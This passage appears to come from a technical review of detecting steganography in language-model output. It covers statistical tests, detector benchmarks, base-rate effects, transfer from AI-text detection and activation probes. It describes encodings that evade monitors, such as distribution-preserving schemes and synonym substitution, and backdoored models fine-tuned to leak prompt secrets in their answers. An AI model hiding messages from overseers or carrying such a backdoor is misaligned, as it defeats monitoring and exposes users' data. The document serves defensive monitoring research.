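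Such a shortage can arise because computers work with a limited number of digits. With a 16-bit secret, a token with a probability of 2⁻²⁴, about one in 17 million, should receive 0.004 of the 65,536 possible values. Rounding may give it none, and then it never appears, or one, and then it appears 256 times as often as it should. Yan and Murawaki point out that a longer secret reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it.

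The test has three steps:

1. At each position, add up the probabilities of all tokens below a chosen threshold, such as 2⁻²⁴.
2. Sum these over the whole collection of texts to get the number of very improbable tokens that honest sampling should produce.
3. Count how many actually appear, and divide the shortfall by its standard error to get a z-score.

A z-score above about 2 or below about -2 rarely occurs by chance. A positive score means the text has too few improbable tokens, and a negative score means it has too many. Fleshman applied the test to pooled text from three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

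| Text | Threshold 2⁻¹⁶ | Threshold 2⁻²⁴ | Threshold 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sampling, standard software | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Honest sampling, alternative method | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Arithmetic coding, 32-bit precision | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic coding, 16-bit precision | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Arithmetic coding, 12-bit precision | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

The test easily detected the two coarser versions of arithmetic coding, though it detected the 16-bit version only with the lowest threshold. Both versions produced too many improbable tokens rather than too few, and Fleshman counts a deviation in either direction as a detection.

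The top row is a false alarm on clean text. The standard sampling function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, adds up probabilities in 32-bit numbers and loses some of the smallest ones. At the middle threshold, exact sampling should have produced about 74 improbable tokens, but only about 19 appeared, for a score of 6.4. The test correctly found a flaw in the sampler, but an analyst who took every shortage as a sign of steganography would have wrongly flagged this text, with stronger evidence than the test found against 32-bit arithmetic coding. Clean samples from the same software would have been a better reference than the ideal distribution.

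Sampling settings can cause a much larger shortage of unlikely tokens. Many deployed models discard these tokens before each draw to avoid nonsense, so their clean text contains none of the tokens that the test counts. Because a shortage is also the test's sign of hidden data, the analyst has to know whether the sampler discarded any tokens.

The test also requires the model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, down to about one in four billion for the lowest threshold, so a service that returns only the few most likely tokens isn't enough. The analyst needs the prompt to compute these probabilities. The test also takes a lot of text. Fleshman used about 880,000 tokens for each honest sampler. In honest text, improbable tokens at the middle threshold appear about once in 12,000 tokens, so even if an encoding never used them, the analyst would need about 107,000 tokens, or over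 700 comments, to reach a z-score of 3.

### What access to the model adds

Fleshman compared detectors with and without access to the generating model. Three models generated comments on news articles, and the covers were ordinary samples from the same model with no hidden message, a control that most text experiments lack. Fleshman used arithmetic coding at 12-bit precision as an example of a scheme with known flaws.

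Text-only classifiers had little power even against this coarse scheme. RoBERTa, the best of four, reached an AUROC of 0.585 on Llama, 0.570 on Qwen and 0.515 on Gemma, the last of which was no different from guessing. One of the three older networks detected the messages only on Llama, and the other two failed on all three models. All four classifiers had only 200 texts of each kind, so more training data might have helped.

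The detector with access to the model passed summaries of each comment's log-probabilities, ranks, entropies and PIT values, along with its length, to a simple classifier. It detected the coarse scheme on all three models with an AUROC of up to 0.67, a clear gain over the text-only classifiers. Even at 0.67, it would rank a clean comment above a stego comment about one time in three. If the scores are roughly normal and independent, averaging them over ten comments from one sender would raise an AUROC of 0.67 to about 0.92.

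All of these tests used the right model and the right articles, so the AUROC of 0.67 is for matched conditions. The experiment doesn't show whether, or how far, it would drop with a wrong prompt or after an unannounced update to the model.

### Encodings that leave nothing to find

A better-matched reference does not help if an encoding leaves the model's distribution unchanged. S then equals Q, so ln(S/Q) is zero for every token and the likelihood test gives every text the same score. Any other test flags clean and stego text equally often. In the image analysts' terms, the intrinsic difficulty is an error rate of 50%, and a detector with the correct reference has zero regret but still does no better than guessing.

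Cryptographers' weaker standard, which rules out detection only by efficient programs, has the same practical result. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) defines security against a warden who knows the model, the tokenizer and everything else about the scheme except the secret key. The warden can query either the encoder or the honest sampler and has to work out which one it is. The definition already gives the warden the correct reference, so an analyst gains nothing by improving their own.

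Fleshman's results are consistent with this theory. Against a scheme with such a proof, RoBERTa's AUROC stayed within 0.007 of guessing, and the detector with access to the model scored between 0.48 and 0.52. The same detector scored between 0.48 and 0.54 when it compared the two honest samplers. If that comparison used all 2,000 texts of each kind, 0.54 is about four standard errors above guessing. The detector may have found a slight difference between two kinds of clean text but none between clean and stego text.

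Most schemes lie somewhere between a crude encoding and a perfect one, and for them the length of the text decides what a matched test can achieve. Pinsker's inequality gives a minimum. When half of the texts carry messages, accuracy over n tokens can't exceed

½ + ½ · √(n · KL / 2)

where KL is the divergence per token in nats. An accuracy of 90% therefore requires at least 1.28/KL tokens. With Dai and Cai's average for Huffman coding on GPT-2, 0.083 nats, that is about 15 tokens. With the ADG figure from Yan and Murawaki, it is about 11,500. These are lower limits, and a real test would need more.

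Researchers disagree about which published schemes are provably secure. Fleshman counts Meteor among them, while Yan and colleagues do not. A proof about exact probabilities also doesn't cover software that rounds them, and Cao, Wang and Hu exploit this gap. An analyst who finds such a flaw learns about only one implementation, and its developer can remove the flaw by using more precise numbers.

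When the text has no statistical flaw left to detect, an analyst needs evidence from outside it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) lists perfectly secure steganography as undetectable by classical methods, which compare a signal with samples of benign text. The paper proposes checking whether access to the signal changes the receiving agent's decisions.

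## One detector, three encodings and held-out topics

Analysts who lack the generating model can still measure how predictable a text is by scoring it with other language models. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) takes this approach and tests one detector against three very different encodings. The covers came from the same models as the stego texts, so the detector could not do well just by distinguishing machine writing from human writing.

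Bauer, Howes and colleagues (2021), in *Passing Covert Messages on Public Platforms*, objected to covers of this kind because people write most of the posts on social media. Dimgba and Williams describe two situations where such covers fit, because the clean traffic around the message is the model's own output. An attacker may intercept a model's answer and replace it with an encoded one, or may take over the part of the serving software that picks each token.

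### Matched answers

Dimgba and Williams generated 160 clean answers with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The answers covered ten topics, half conversational and half technical, and were about 64 or 256 tokens long. They then tried to make three encoded versions of each answer.

| Encoding | What changes | Hidden bits per text |
|---|---|---|
| Token rank | Almost every token choice | One per token |
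| Synonym substitution | A few words | One to four |
| Unicode | Invisible characters before the last punctuation mark | Eight |

The synonym and Unicode versions are edits of the clean answer. The rank version is a new answer from the same model to the same prompt, with the same number of tokens. About a third of the clean answers contained no word that the synonym code could use, and a few rank encodings failed. This left 104 clean answers with all three encoded versions, for a total of 416 texts.

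Two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, scored every text. Ten of the detector's 17 features describe how likely the tokens were under each model: the average log-probability, the perplexity, the variance, the share of very unlikely tokens, and how much the average differs between sentences. Another five compare the two models' scores. The last two measure whether the text answers the prompt and how close it stays in meaning to a paraphrase.

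A logistic regression multiplied each feature by a weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a probability that the text carried a message. It used the same weights for all three encodings. A simple scanner also checked for invisible characters, and any text it flagged received the highest possible score.

To test the detector on new subjects, the team trained it on nine topics and tested it on the tenth, holding out each topic once. They used only the training topics to set two alarm thresholds. They chose one to flag 1% of clean texts and a much looser one to get the best F1 score.

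### Results by encoding

| Texts | AUROC against clean texts | Flagged at the strict threshold | Flagged at the loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token rank | 0.986 | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Synonym | 0.725 | 1 of 104 | 72 of 104 |
| Unicode | 1.000 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Clean | – | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 |

The perfect Unicode score comes from the scanner's fixed rule, so it doesn't measure what the detector learned. Even this rule depends on the cover source, because one of the characters that carried the hidden bits, the zero-width non-joiner, is part of ordinary Persian spelling. A scanner that works perfectly on English answers could therefore flag a lot of clean Persian text. Dimgba and Williams say that such rules need testing on multilingual text before deployment.

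Rank encoding is easy to detect because it ignores how much more likely one token is than another. In effect, the secret bits make the sender use the model's second choice about half the time. Suppose the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.90 and its second 0.05. Honest sampling would pick the second choice once in twenty draws, while the sender picks it once in two. The divergence at this step is

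0.5 · ln(0.5/0.90) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.86 nats,

about ten times the average that Dai and Cai measured for Huffman coding on GPT-2. The damage is sometimes visible to a reader. One rank-encoded answer about time management contained "pro Crastination", "calenders" and "schedulING".

Synonym substitution changes few words. In a 67-token answer about debugging, rank encoding hid 67 bits, while synonym substitution hid two by changing "Start" to "Begin" and "Use" to "Apply". Even if each new word were 20 times less likely than the old one (a difference of 3 nats), the answer's average log-probability per token would fall by only 6/67, or 0.09 nats. Clean answers to different questions probably differ by more than that. A substitution can also make a text more predictable if the new word is more common.

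### What a flag is worth

A flag is useful only if stego texts set it off more often than clean texts do. Bayes' theorem expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (share of stego texts flagged / share of clean texts flagged)

If one text in 1,000 carries a rank-encoded message, the odds before a flag are 1 to 999. At the strict threshold, the detector flagged 51 of 104 rank texts and 1 of 104 clean texts, a ratio of 51. The odds after a flag are therefore 51 to 999, so about 5% of flags would be correct.

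For synonyms the ratio is 1, because the detector flagged one of 104 synonym texts and one of 104 clean texts. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 999, and a flagged text is no more likely to contain a synonym-encoded message than a text picked at random.

The next table applies the same rates to 100,000 texts, of which 100 carry a message.

| Encoding and threshold | Stego texts flagged | Clean texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
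|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, strict | 49 | 961 | 4.9% |
| Synonym, strict | 1 | 961 | 0.1% |
| Rank, loose | 100 | 33,620 | 0.3% |
| Synonym, loose | 69 | 33,620 | 0.2% |

Loosening the threshold finds more messages, but it also raises so many false alarms that the real detections are hard to pick out. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, a flag makes another model rewrite the answer to destroy any message in its wording. When every synonym text was rewritten, the full message was lost in 103 of 104 cases. When only flagged texts were rewritten, it was lost in one case at the strict threshold and 72 at the loose one, but the loose threshold also led to a third of the clean answers being rewritten.

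Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for computer intrusions. In the example, a small network produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one ordinary record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Once the detection rate is reasonably high, raising it further hardly helps, because the share of correct alarms depends mostly on how many false alarms the ordinary records produce. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms.

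The 5% share of correct flags for rank encoding is very uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm. If the texts were independent, one flag among 104 clean texts would be compatible with a true false-positive rate between about 0.02% and 5%, so the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 1% to two thirds. The threshold is also uncertain because nine topics supply at most 144 clean answers, and a 1% false-positive target therefore depends on the one or two that score highest.

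Even if the detector still caught 49% of rank texts, its false-positive rate would have to be about one in 2,000 for half of its flags to be right at this base rate. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 clean texts with no false alarms.

Bauer and colleagues used a stricter threshold in their test, which compared posts from the social network Mastodon with stego text from GPT-2. Their best detector had an AUROC of 0.795. With the false-positive rate held to 0.1%, it caught 22% of stego posts, and if one post in 1,000 carried a message, 18% of its flags would be correct. At the thresholds the two teams chose, the detector with the much lower AUROC produced the more trustworthy flags. A stricter threshold might also make the flags for rank encoding more trustworthy, but 104 clean texts are too few to tell. The 18% is also rough, because the test had 1,000 clean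 posts and a 0.1% false-positive rate therefore amounts to one false positive.

Judging whole accounts instead of single texts can help, because one sender's texts may contain many hidden messages. Bauer and colleagues simulated 10,000 users, 1% of whom sent hidden messages, with 100 posts per user. When 40 of a sender's posts carried a hidden message, 53% of the flagged accounts belonged to senders, but this fell below 5% when only 10 posts carried one. A sender can therefore stay hidden by posting more ordinary text.

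### How pooling hides the weak spot

Across all three encodings together, the detector's AUROC was 0.904, which sounds like a good detector with some room for improvement. When several kinds of stego text share the same clean texts, the pooled AUROC is the average of the separate ones, weighted by how many texts of each kind the test contains. Here the three groups were equal:

(0.986 + 0.725 + 1.000) / 3 ≈ 0.904

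The pooled figure thus depends on the mix of encodings the experimenter chose. Leaving out the Unicode texts would lower it to 0.856. With the same detector, it would be 0.752 if nine tenths of the stego texts used synonyms and the other two encodings shared the rest. A sender who knows that synonyms evade the detector has good reason to use only synonyms.

The pooled detection rate has the same problem. At the strict threshold, the detector caught half of all stego texts (156 of 312), but 104 of the texts it caught were Unicode texts and only one used synonyms.

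Even the AUROC for a single encoding is a poor guide to how many texts a detector will flag at a strict threshold. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to it. At the strict threshold, the detector flagged 51 rank texts and 1 synonym text, whereas the separate AUROCs would imply about 81 and 7 if its scores had followed bell curves of equal width.

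F1 is no better here. The pooled F1 was 0.893, but a detector that flagged every text would have scored 0.857, because three quarters of the texts carried a message. Yan and colleagues note that accuracy, precision and F1 are suitable only when the classes are roughly balanced.

### A weak signal or a mismatch

The failure on synonyms looks like a mismatch, since the detector handles one encoding well and misses another. Training on the right source or encoding should largely remove the regret that a mismatch causes, but when the signal is weak, intrinsic difficulty is high and even a matched detector does badly.

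Dimgba and Williams also trained a separate classifier on only the synonym texts and their clean originals. Its AUROC was 0.738, compared with 0.725 for the shared detector. The two sets of texts differed slightly (108 pairs instead of 104), and the uncertainty in each figure, about 0.05 either way, is much larger than the gap. Sharing weights with two other encodings therefore barely reduced the detector's performance on synonyms. Even the classifier trained only on synonyms ranked a clean text above a stego text about one time in four, which points to a weak signal much more than to a mismatch.

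Intrinsic difficulty depends on the detector, however. Most of the 17 features are averages over a whole answer, so a change of one or two words has little effect on them. The synonym classifier was also trained on only about a hundred pairs. The result shows that these features barely detect synonym substitution. A detector with a list of likely substitutions, or with the generating model's probabilities, might find much more.

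Image analysts can make the signal stronger by hiding more data in the same kind of picture. In *IStego100K* (2019), one detector's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 79.6% as the embedding rate went from 0.1 to 0.4. With a synonym code, analysts can raise the rate only a little before they run out of suitable words.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a detector is failing because the covers come from a new source or because the message is too small to find. The method of Lerch-Hostalot and Megías can predict a high error rate without labels by counting contradictions between two detectors. But the contradictions increase in both cases, so an analyst can't identify the cause from the count alone.

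New clean samples from the right source can correct a mismatch, but they do not strengthen a weak signal. More text from the same sender does, but it can also make a mismatched detector more confident in a wrong answer, as with the likelihood test.

### What held-out topics test

Each round of testing removed everything about one topic from the training data, including both models' answers at both lengths and all their encoded versions. This is a sound precaution because a synonym text differs from its clean original by a few words, and a random split could have put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

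The results therefore include some cover-source mismatch, because the test topics were new to the detector. The mismatch can't have reduced detection of rank encoding much, since the AUROC was still 0.986. Its effect on detecting synonym encoding is unknown, because *STEGOGUARD-LM* does not report results for a detector trained and tested on the same topics. The shift was probably mild, since all the prompts led to short assistant-style answers of fixed length.

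Everything else about the source stayed the same. Every training set included texts from both generators, with the same sampling settings, and all three encodings. The experiment therefore measures how unevenly one detector responds to encodings it has already seen, not how it would do on a third model or a fourth encoding. Dimgba and Williams say that other generators and encoders need separate tests.

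A higher temperature alone could raise the false-positive rate, because it makes text less predictable, as rank encoding does. All the clean answers came from a temperature of 0.7, so the rate at 1.0 or above could be much higher than 1%.

The most important untested encodings are those that preserve the model's distribution. The 17 features would presumably fail against them, as other trained detectors have. People did no better when Yan and Murawaki gave three judges a mixture of ordinary and stego texts from GPT-2. The judges were right 47.8% of the time.

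A test by Bauer and colleagues suggests how much worse a detector can perform when the sender's generator is unfamiliar. The sender used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Mastodon posts. When the detector was trained on text from the untuned GPT-2 instead, its AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.706. The loss was far larger at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the share of stego posts it caught fell by two thirds, from 22.1% to 7.4%. Because people wrote the covers, part of the loss may be in recognising machine writing rather than steganography.

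## What detectors of AI-written text show about new prompts and new generators

Few steganalysis experiments change only the generator, although Bauer and colleagues did so, and almost none change only the prompt. Combining results from different teams can't replace such experiments because the field lacks a common benchmark, which Yan and colleagues list among its open problems. Researchers who detect AI-written text have tested each change separately. They fine-tune much the same networks as steganalysts do, but to distinguish human writing from a model's, with no hidden message in either.

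### Changing one condition at a time

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, varied the prompt, the generator and the domain separately. They collected 3,000 human texts from each of four domains: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven open models, with 14 to 123 billion parameters, then wrote a counterpart to every text under six kinds of prompt:

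- a plain request with the title or topic (zero-shot)
- the same request plus "let's think step by step"
- step-by-step instructions built around one human text
- a request to imitate the style of one human text
- three human texts as examples (3-shot)
- a plain request, followed by up to three rounds of self-criticism and rewriting

This produced 504,000 AI texts. The team removed obvious giveaways such as "Certainly!" and bullet points. They then fine-tuned two networks, a multilingual RoBERTa and the similar DeBERTa, separately on each combination of prompt, model and domain, which gave 168 detectors per network. Each test set was half human and half AI text. The prompt tests kept the model and domain fixed, and the other tests used only zero-shot prompts.

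Matched detectors were usually more than 98% accurate on abstracts, news and reviews, but these RoBERTa results show that some conditions were hard even for a matched detector.

| Text | Zero-shot | 3-shot |
|---|---|---|
| News, Llama 70B | 99.0% | 78.2% |
| News, Qwen 14B | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Answers, Llama 70B | 84.8% | 82.9% |
| Answers, Qwen 14B | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Average of all models and domains | 97.8% | 96.2% |

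When the prompt included three examples, Llama's news was so hard to recognise that even a detector trained on the same kind of text misclassified a fifth of the test set. A detector trained on text from another prompt could therefore have a high error rate on this news but almost no regret, which is the extra error caused by a mismatch.

### What each change cost

Detectors transferred worst to and from the 3-shot prompt, with accuracy falling to between 80% and 89%. Changes among the other prompts had only minor effects. Compared with the matched averages in the table, the 3-shot results show a regret of roughly 7 to 18 points. On average, 3-shot text is inherently only slightly harder to detect than zero-shot text, so mismatch accounts for most of the drop.

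Examples in the prompt don't always make a model's writing more human. For six of the seven models, the matched RoBERTa detector was more accurate on 3-shot abstracts than on zero-shot ones. In one case that Xia and colleagues print, DeepSeek was given three sample abstracts and wrote a long summary under headings instead of an abstract. A detector trained on such summaries can spot them easily, but they look nothing like the zero-shot abstracts that another detector learned from. The 3-shot prompts also left out the target length that the zero-shot prompts gave, so differences in length may explain part of the loss.

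Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar performed poorly on Llama's text, while transfer between the other models was more stable. Llama's zero-shot text was slightly harder to detect even in matched tests, where RoBERTa averaged 95.3%. That can't be the main reason for the poor transfer, because DeepSeek's and Mistral's text was nearly as hard (96.4% and 96.5%) and didn't cause the same problem. The DeepSeek model in this study is itself a Llama network retrained on another model's output, so a shared base model seems to be a poor guide to whether two generators count as one source.

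Changing the domain lowered scores the most. Detectors trained on abstracts scored as low as 57% on news, where matched RoBERTa detectors averaged 99.6%, a regret of about 43 points. Detectors trained on reviews or answers transferred better to news. As with the Nikon images, a high matched score did not mean that a source was good for training.

### Which class moved

In terms of cover-source mismatch, human writing corresponds to the covers and AI writing to the stego texts. A new prompt or generator changes only the AI writing. Because the human half of the test stays the same, a given detector's false-positive rate can't change, and any accuracy it loses comes from missing more AI texts. Suppose a detector is 98% accurate on the prompt it was trained on and 80% accurate on a new one. Errors on human text make up at most 2 percentage points of the 20% error rate on the new prompt, so the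 detector misses between 36% and 40% of the AI texts.

The prompt and generator results are therefore closer to stego-scheme mismatch than to cover-source mismatch. Only the domain tests changed the covers, and they produced by far the largest loss. A monitor that looks for hidden messages in a model's output is more exposed to cover-source mismatch, because its clean texts also come from the model and change with any new prompt or generator.

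### Newer detectors and models

Commercial detectors train on much broader data, but a change of prompt still affects them. Epoch AI tested three of them, in the versions available in June 2026, on passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model read five passages by one author and wrote a new piece in that author's style. It then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a short, plain prompt. The test used 297 passages of each kind and 495 human-written ones.

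| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain prompt, missed | Imitation, missed | Imitated scientific writing, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

The topic and generator stayed the same, so the prompt caused the difference. These figures aren't regrets, though, because nobody trained a detector on the imitations to measure how hard they are to detect without a mismatch. Which generator was hardest to detect also depended on the detector. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations and 5% of GPT-5.5's, while Originality.ai missed 14% and 27%. Many existing detectors also struggled with *DACTYL* (2025), a collection of AI texts written largely from one or a few examples.

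Broad training can work very well on ordinary prompts. Chicago Booth describes a comparison of four detectors in which Pangram's AUROC never fell below 0.998 for any model or type of writing. The open-source alternatives did far worse, labelling up to 78% of human text as AI-generated, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). A new kind of human writing can thus cause many false alarms, whereas the prompt tests could only produce misses.

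The choice of training method can matter more on text from a new source than on a detector's own test set. *DACTYL* (2025) trained classifiers with the standard loss function and with one designed for ranking problems. The standard classifiers did marginally better on the paper's own test set. On student essays from another source, at the lowest false-positive rates, the best of the alternative classifiers led by about 50 points of F1, averaged over the two classes.

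### Which features go with the loss

To explain the transfer results, Xia and colleagues measured 80 features of the text, such as the share of past-tense verbs. For each feature they took the gap between human and AI writing in the training condition and subtracted the gap in the test condition:

shift = (human − AI, in training) − (human − AI, in testing)

They then correlated this shift with accuracy over all pairs of training and test conditions. The next table shows which feature correlated most strongly with accuracy for each network, and the size of that correlation. The last column counts the features that stayed significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

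| What changed | DeBERTa | RoBERTa | Features left, DeBERTa and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Passive voice, 0.11 | Present tense, 0.12 | 2 and 3 |
| Generator | Past tense, 0.42 | The pronoun "it", 0.39 | 15 and 28 |
| Domain | Passive voice, 0.30 | Passive voice, 0.29 | 0 and 0 |

In a linear fit, the best single feature accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy (the squared correlation) for transfer between generators, and only about 1% for transfer between prompts. Some individual settings show much stronger correlations. On Llama's reviews, the number of short sentences correlated with transfer between prompts at more than 0.7. But that setting has only 36 pairs of conditions, and the best of 80 unrelated features would typically reach about 0.43 by chance.

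Changes in wording may do harm even though the overall figures are low, because the formula can miss losses in accuracy. It gives the shift a sign, so a move from one prompt to another and the move back get opposite values. As a result, the correlation reflects only losses that are larger in one direction than in the other. Suppose the gap is 2 under prompt A and 5 under prompt B. The shift is −3 from A to B and +3 from B to A. If accuracy falls from 99% to 85% in both directions, the correlation is zero, although both changes of prompt reduced accuracy.

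It also misses any change that affects both classes equally. If abstracts contain more passives than news by the same amount in human and AI writing, the gap between the classes stays the same and the shift is zero. A detector fitted to the rate of passives in abstracts would still misjudge news. This may be one reason no feature survived the correction in the domain comparisons, where the losses were largest. Xia and colleagues suspect broader differences between the domains and stress that their correlations don't establish causes.

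*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) covers 284 features, 30 models and 10 domains. It finds that lexical richness separates human from AI text across models and domains, while other signals depend on how the text was generated. A steganalyst can't rely on lexical richness in the same way, because clean and stego texts from the same model have largely similar vocabulary patterns.

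### How far the analogy holds

A steganalyst who compares two outputs of the same model often has only a weak signal, as the AUROC of 0.725 for synonym substitution showed, whereas a detector of AI writing has a strong one. The same change of source can therefore harm steganalysis more than it harms the detection of AI writing, as the next example illustrates with invented numbers.

Suppose a detector's scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is halfway between the average score for clean texts and the average for texts it should flag. These averages are 4 units apart for a strong signal and 1 unit apart for a weak one. A new prompt raises every score in both classes by 1 unit.

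| | Strong signal | Weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, before and after | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| Average error before | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| Average error after | 8.0% | 37.9% |
| Clean text flagged before | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| Clean text flagged after | 15.9% | 69.1% |

The regret is similar in both cases, about 6 and 7 points, but with the weak signal the detector now flags more than two thirds of clean text. Regret doesn't reflect this difference well, because a detector that starts at 31% error can get only 19 points worse before it is guessing. This suggests that the losses in AI-text detection understate what a steganalyst should expect, especially in false alarms.

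The AUROC row supports the opposite view, because both classes moved together and the detector ranks the texts exactly as well as before. An analyst with clean samples from the new prompt could recover all the lost performance by raising the threshold by 1 unit, without any labelled stego text. That correction would not work in Xia and colleagues' prompt tests, where only the AI texts moved and the distance between the classes changed. If prompts mostly shift clean and stego text together, the results of those tests overstate how much of the problem would remain after the threshold is adjusted.

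It is unknown how often the shifts cancel, and there is reason to doubt that they cancel fully. The distortion from an encoding depends on the probabilities it starts from, so the encoding should leave a different trace when the prompt calls for formulaic answers than when it calls for a story. A new generator also changes those probabilities. A new prompt or generator would therefore alter both the signal and the background.

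Detectors that score texts with a language model instead of a trained classifier still depend on a source. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) found that training-free detectors are highly sensitive to which model stands in for the generator, while trained detectors degrade sharply outside their training domain.

### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would copy the design of Xia and colleagues but replace the human texts with ordinary model output that has no hidden message, matched to the stego texts in model, prompt, settings and length. The test would include a crude encoding, such as Huffman coding. As a check, it would also include an encoding that preserves the model's distribution, on which no detector should do better than chance. The experimenter would train a detector on each combination of generator and prompt, then test it on combinations that differ only in the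 prompt or only in the generator.

Three measurements on each new combination would separate the explanations:

1. The false-positive rate and the share of stego texts caught, at the old threshold.
2. The same two rates after resetting the threshold with clean samples from the new combination.
3. The AUROC, compared with that of a detector trained on the new combination.

If the shifts cancel, the old threshold fails, but resetting it with clean samples corrects the problem, and the AUROC matches that of the detector trained on the new prompt or generator. If the AUROC falls well below that level, the new prompt or generator has changed the signal the detector relies on, and using clean samples to move the threshold won't restore it. The same data would also show how far the human-versus-AI results carry over to steganalysis. Pairing the old clean texts with the new stego texts recreates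 Xia and colleagues' prompt tests, in which only one class changes, and the difference between that result and the full test's measures the added effect of changing the covers.

Confirming a false-positive rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean texts for every combination. This is feasible with open models, since Xia and colleagues generated that many texts for each of their 168 combinations.

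## Detectors that read a model's activations and need a clean copy of it

An organisation that runs a language model on its own computers can read the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and its activations, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text. A detector can therefore look for a hidden message inside the model that is writing it, as well as in the text.

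Researchers have mostly studied this in models that someone has tampered with. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models to hide a short secret from the prompt, such as a password, in otherwise ordinary answers. An attacker could share such a model online as an improved version of a popular one. If a company used it on private documents and published the answers, the attacker could recover the company's secrets from those answers alone. The best model passed on a complete 32-bit secret in 87% of its answers to familiar prompts.

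The analyst's clean reference here is the base model, the version that existed before the tampering, instead of a collection of ordinary texts.

### Why the text is weak evidence

The base model's probabilities are the wrong reference for the statistical tests described earlier if the suspect model has been fine-tuned, because even innocent fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) make this objection in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* and add that hiding a message may require only a small change.

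Suppose the base model gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the message calls for the second. The smallest change that makes them equally likely gives both the geometric mean, √(0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.387, and then rescales all the probabilities. Before rescaling they add up to 2 × 0.387 + 0.2 ≈ 0.9746, and the divergence from the base model is

ln(1/0.9746) ≈ 0.026 nats.

This is less than a third of Dai and Cai's average for Huffman coding. Westphal and colleagues apply the figure to a scheme that hides ten bits in every token, which is too optimistic because such a scheme divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups, and even the most likely token in the required group usually has a low probability. If that probability were 0.001, the same formula would give about 1.0 nats, 40 times as much. Large messages may therefore leave a strong trace, but the analyst still can't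 tell from the divergence alone whether a message or innocent fine-tuning caused it.

### Reading the secret from the activations

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* instead measures how easily an analyst can read the secret from the model's activations:

1. Put a different known secret into each of 1,000 prompts and let the suspect model answer.
2. Record the activations at four layers while the model writes 32 tokens.
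3. On 800 of the answers, fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts the secret from the activations.
4. Test the probe on the other 200 answers.
5. Do the same with the base model and compare the scores.

This method needs no labelled stego text because the analyst chose the secrets. Every prompt contains its secret in plain text, so even a clean model's activations hold some trace of it. The analyst uses the base model to measure how much trace to expect.

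One type of probe predicts each hidden bit, which requires knowledge of the encoding. On most tampered models it got 95% to 100% of the bits right at the last layer, compared with about 60% on the base models. The high accuracy is unsurprising because the last layer's activations determine the next token, so they must contain any bit that the token carries. An analyst who knew the encoding could also decode the text without the probe.

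The other type of detector doesn't need to know the encoding. It uses ridge regression, a linear fit that keeps its coefficients small, to predict the numbers the model uses to represent the secret's letters. Its score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The tampered models scored higher than their base models, though the gap was less clear for Ministral-8B when training changed all its weights. The signal also remained when a quarter of the training data was ordinary instruction-following, which makes a tampered model more useful and so more likely to spread. One Llama model trained on this mix scored 0.51, compared with 0.18 for its base model.

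Westphal and colleagues also scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. In one version of this control, the probe's score rose from 0.34 to 0.42 and 0.49 on two Llama models, and from 0.25 to 0.51 on a Ministral model. It fell to 0.22 on the Ministral model with all its weights retrained, so the probe failed to detect that model.

All of these tests presented the secret in the format used in training, for example after the word "Key". An analyst who doesn't know the attacker's format would have to guess it.

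### When the encoding itself fails

A probe can find a hidden message only if the model is hiding one at the time. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* tested the encoding separately on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that carried all 32 bits correctly. The encoding also differs slightly between the first row and the other two.

| Model | Trained on | Wikipedia summaries | Helpful instructions | Other general instructions |
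|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, all weights | Wikipedia summaries | 75 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama, LoRA | Wikipedia summaries | 48 | 39 | 42 |
| Ministral, all weights | Helpful instructions | 0 | 78 | 61 |

No model trained on the instructions exceeded 5% recovery on Wikipedia summaries. The encoding usually failed, so the attacker didn't receive the complete secret, and a probe that finds nothing in such answers may be right. The detector fails when the secret gets out and the probe misses it, so a fair test has to measure recovery and detection on the same prompts. A model that passes on one kind of prompt may still leak secrets on another.

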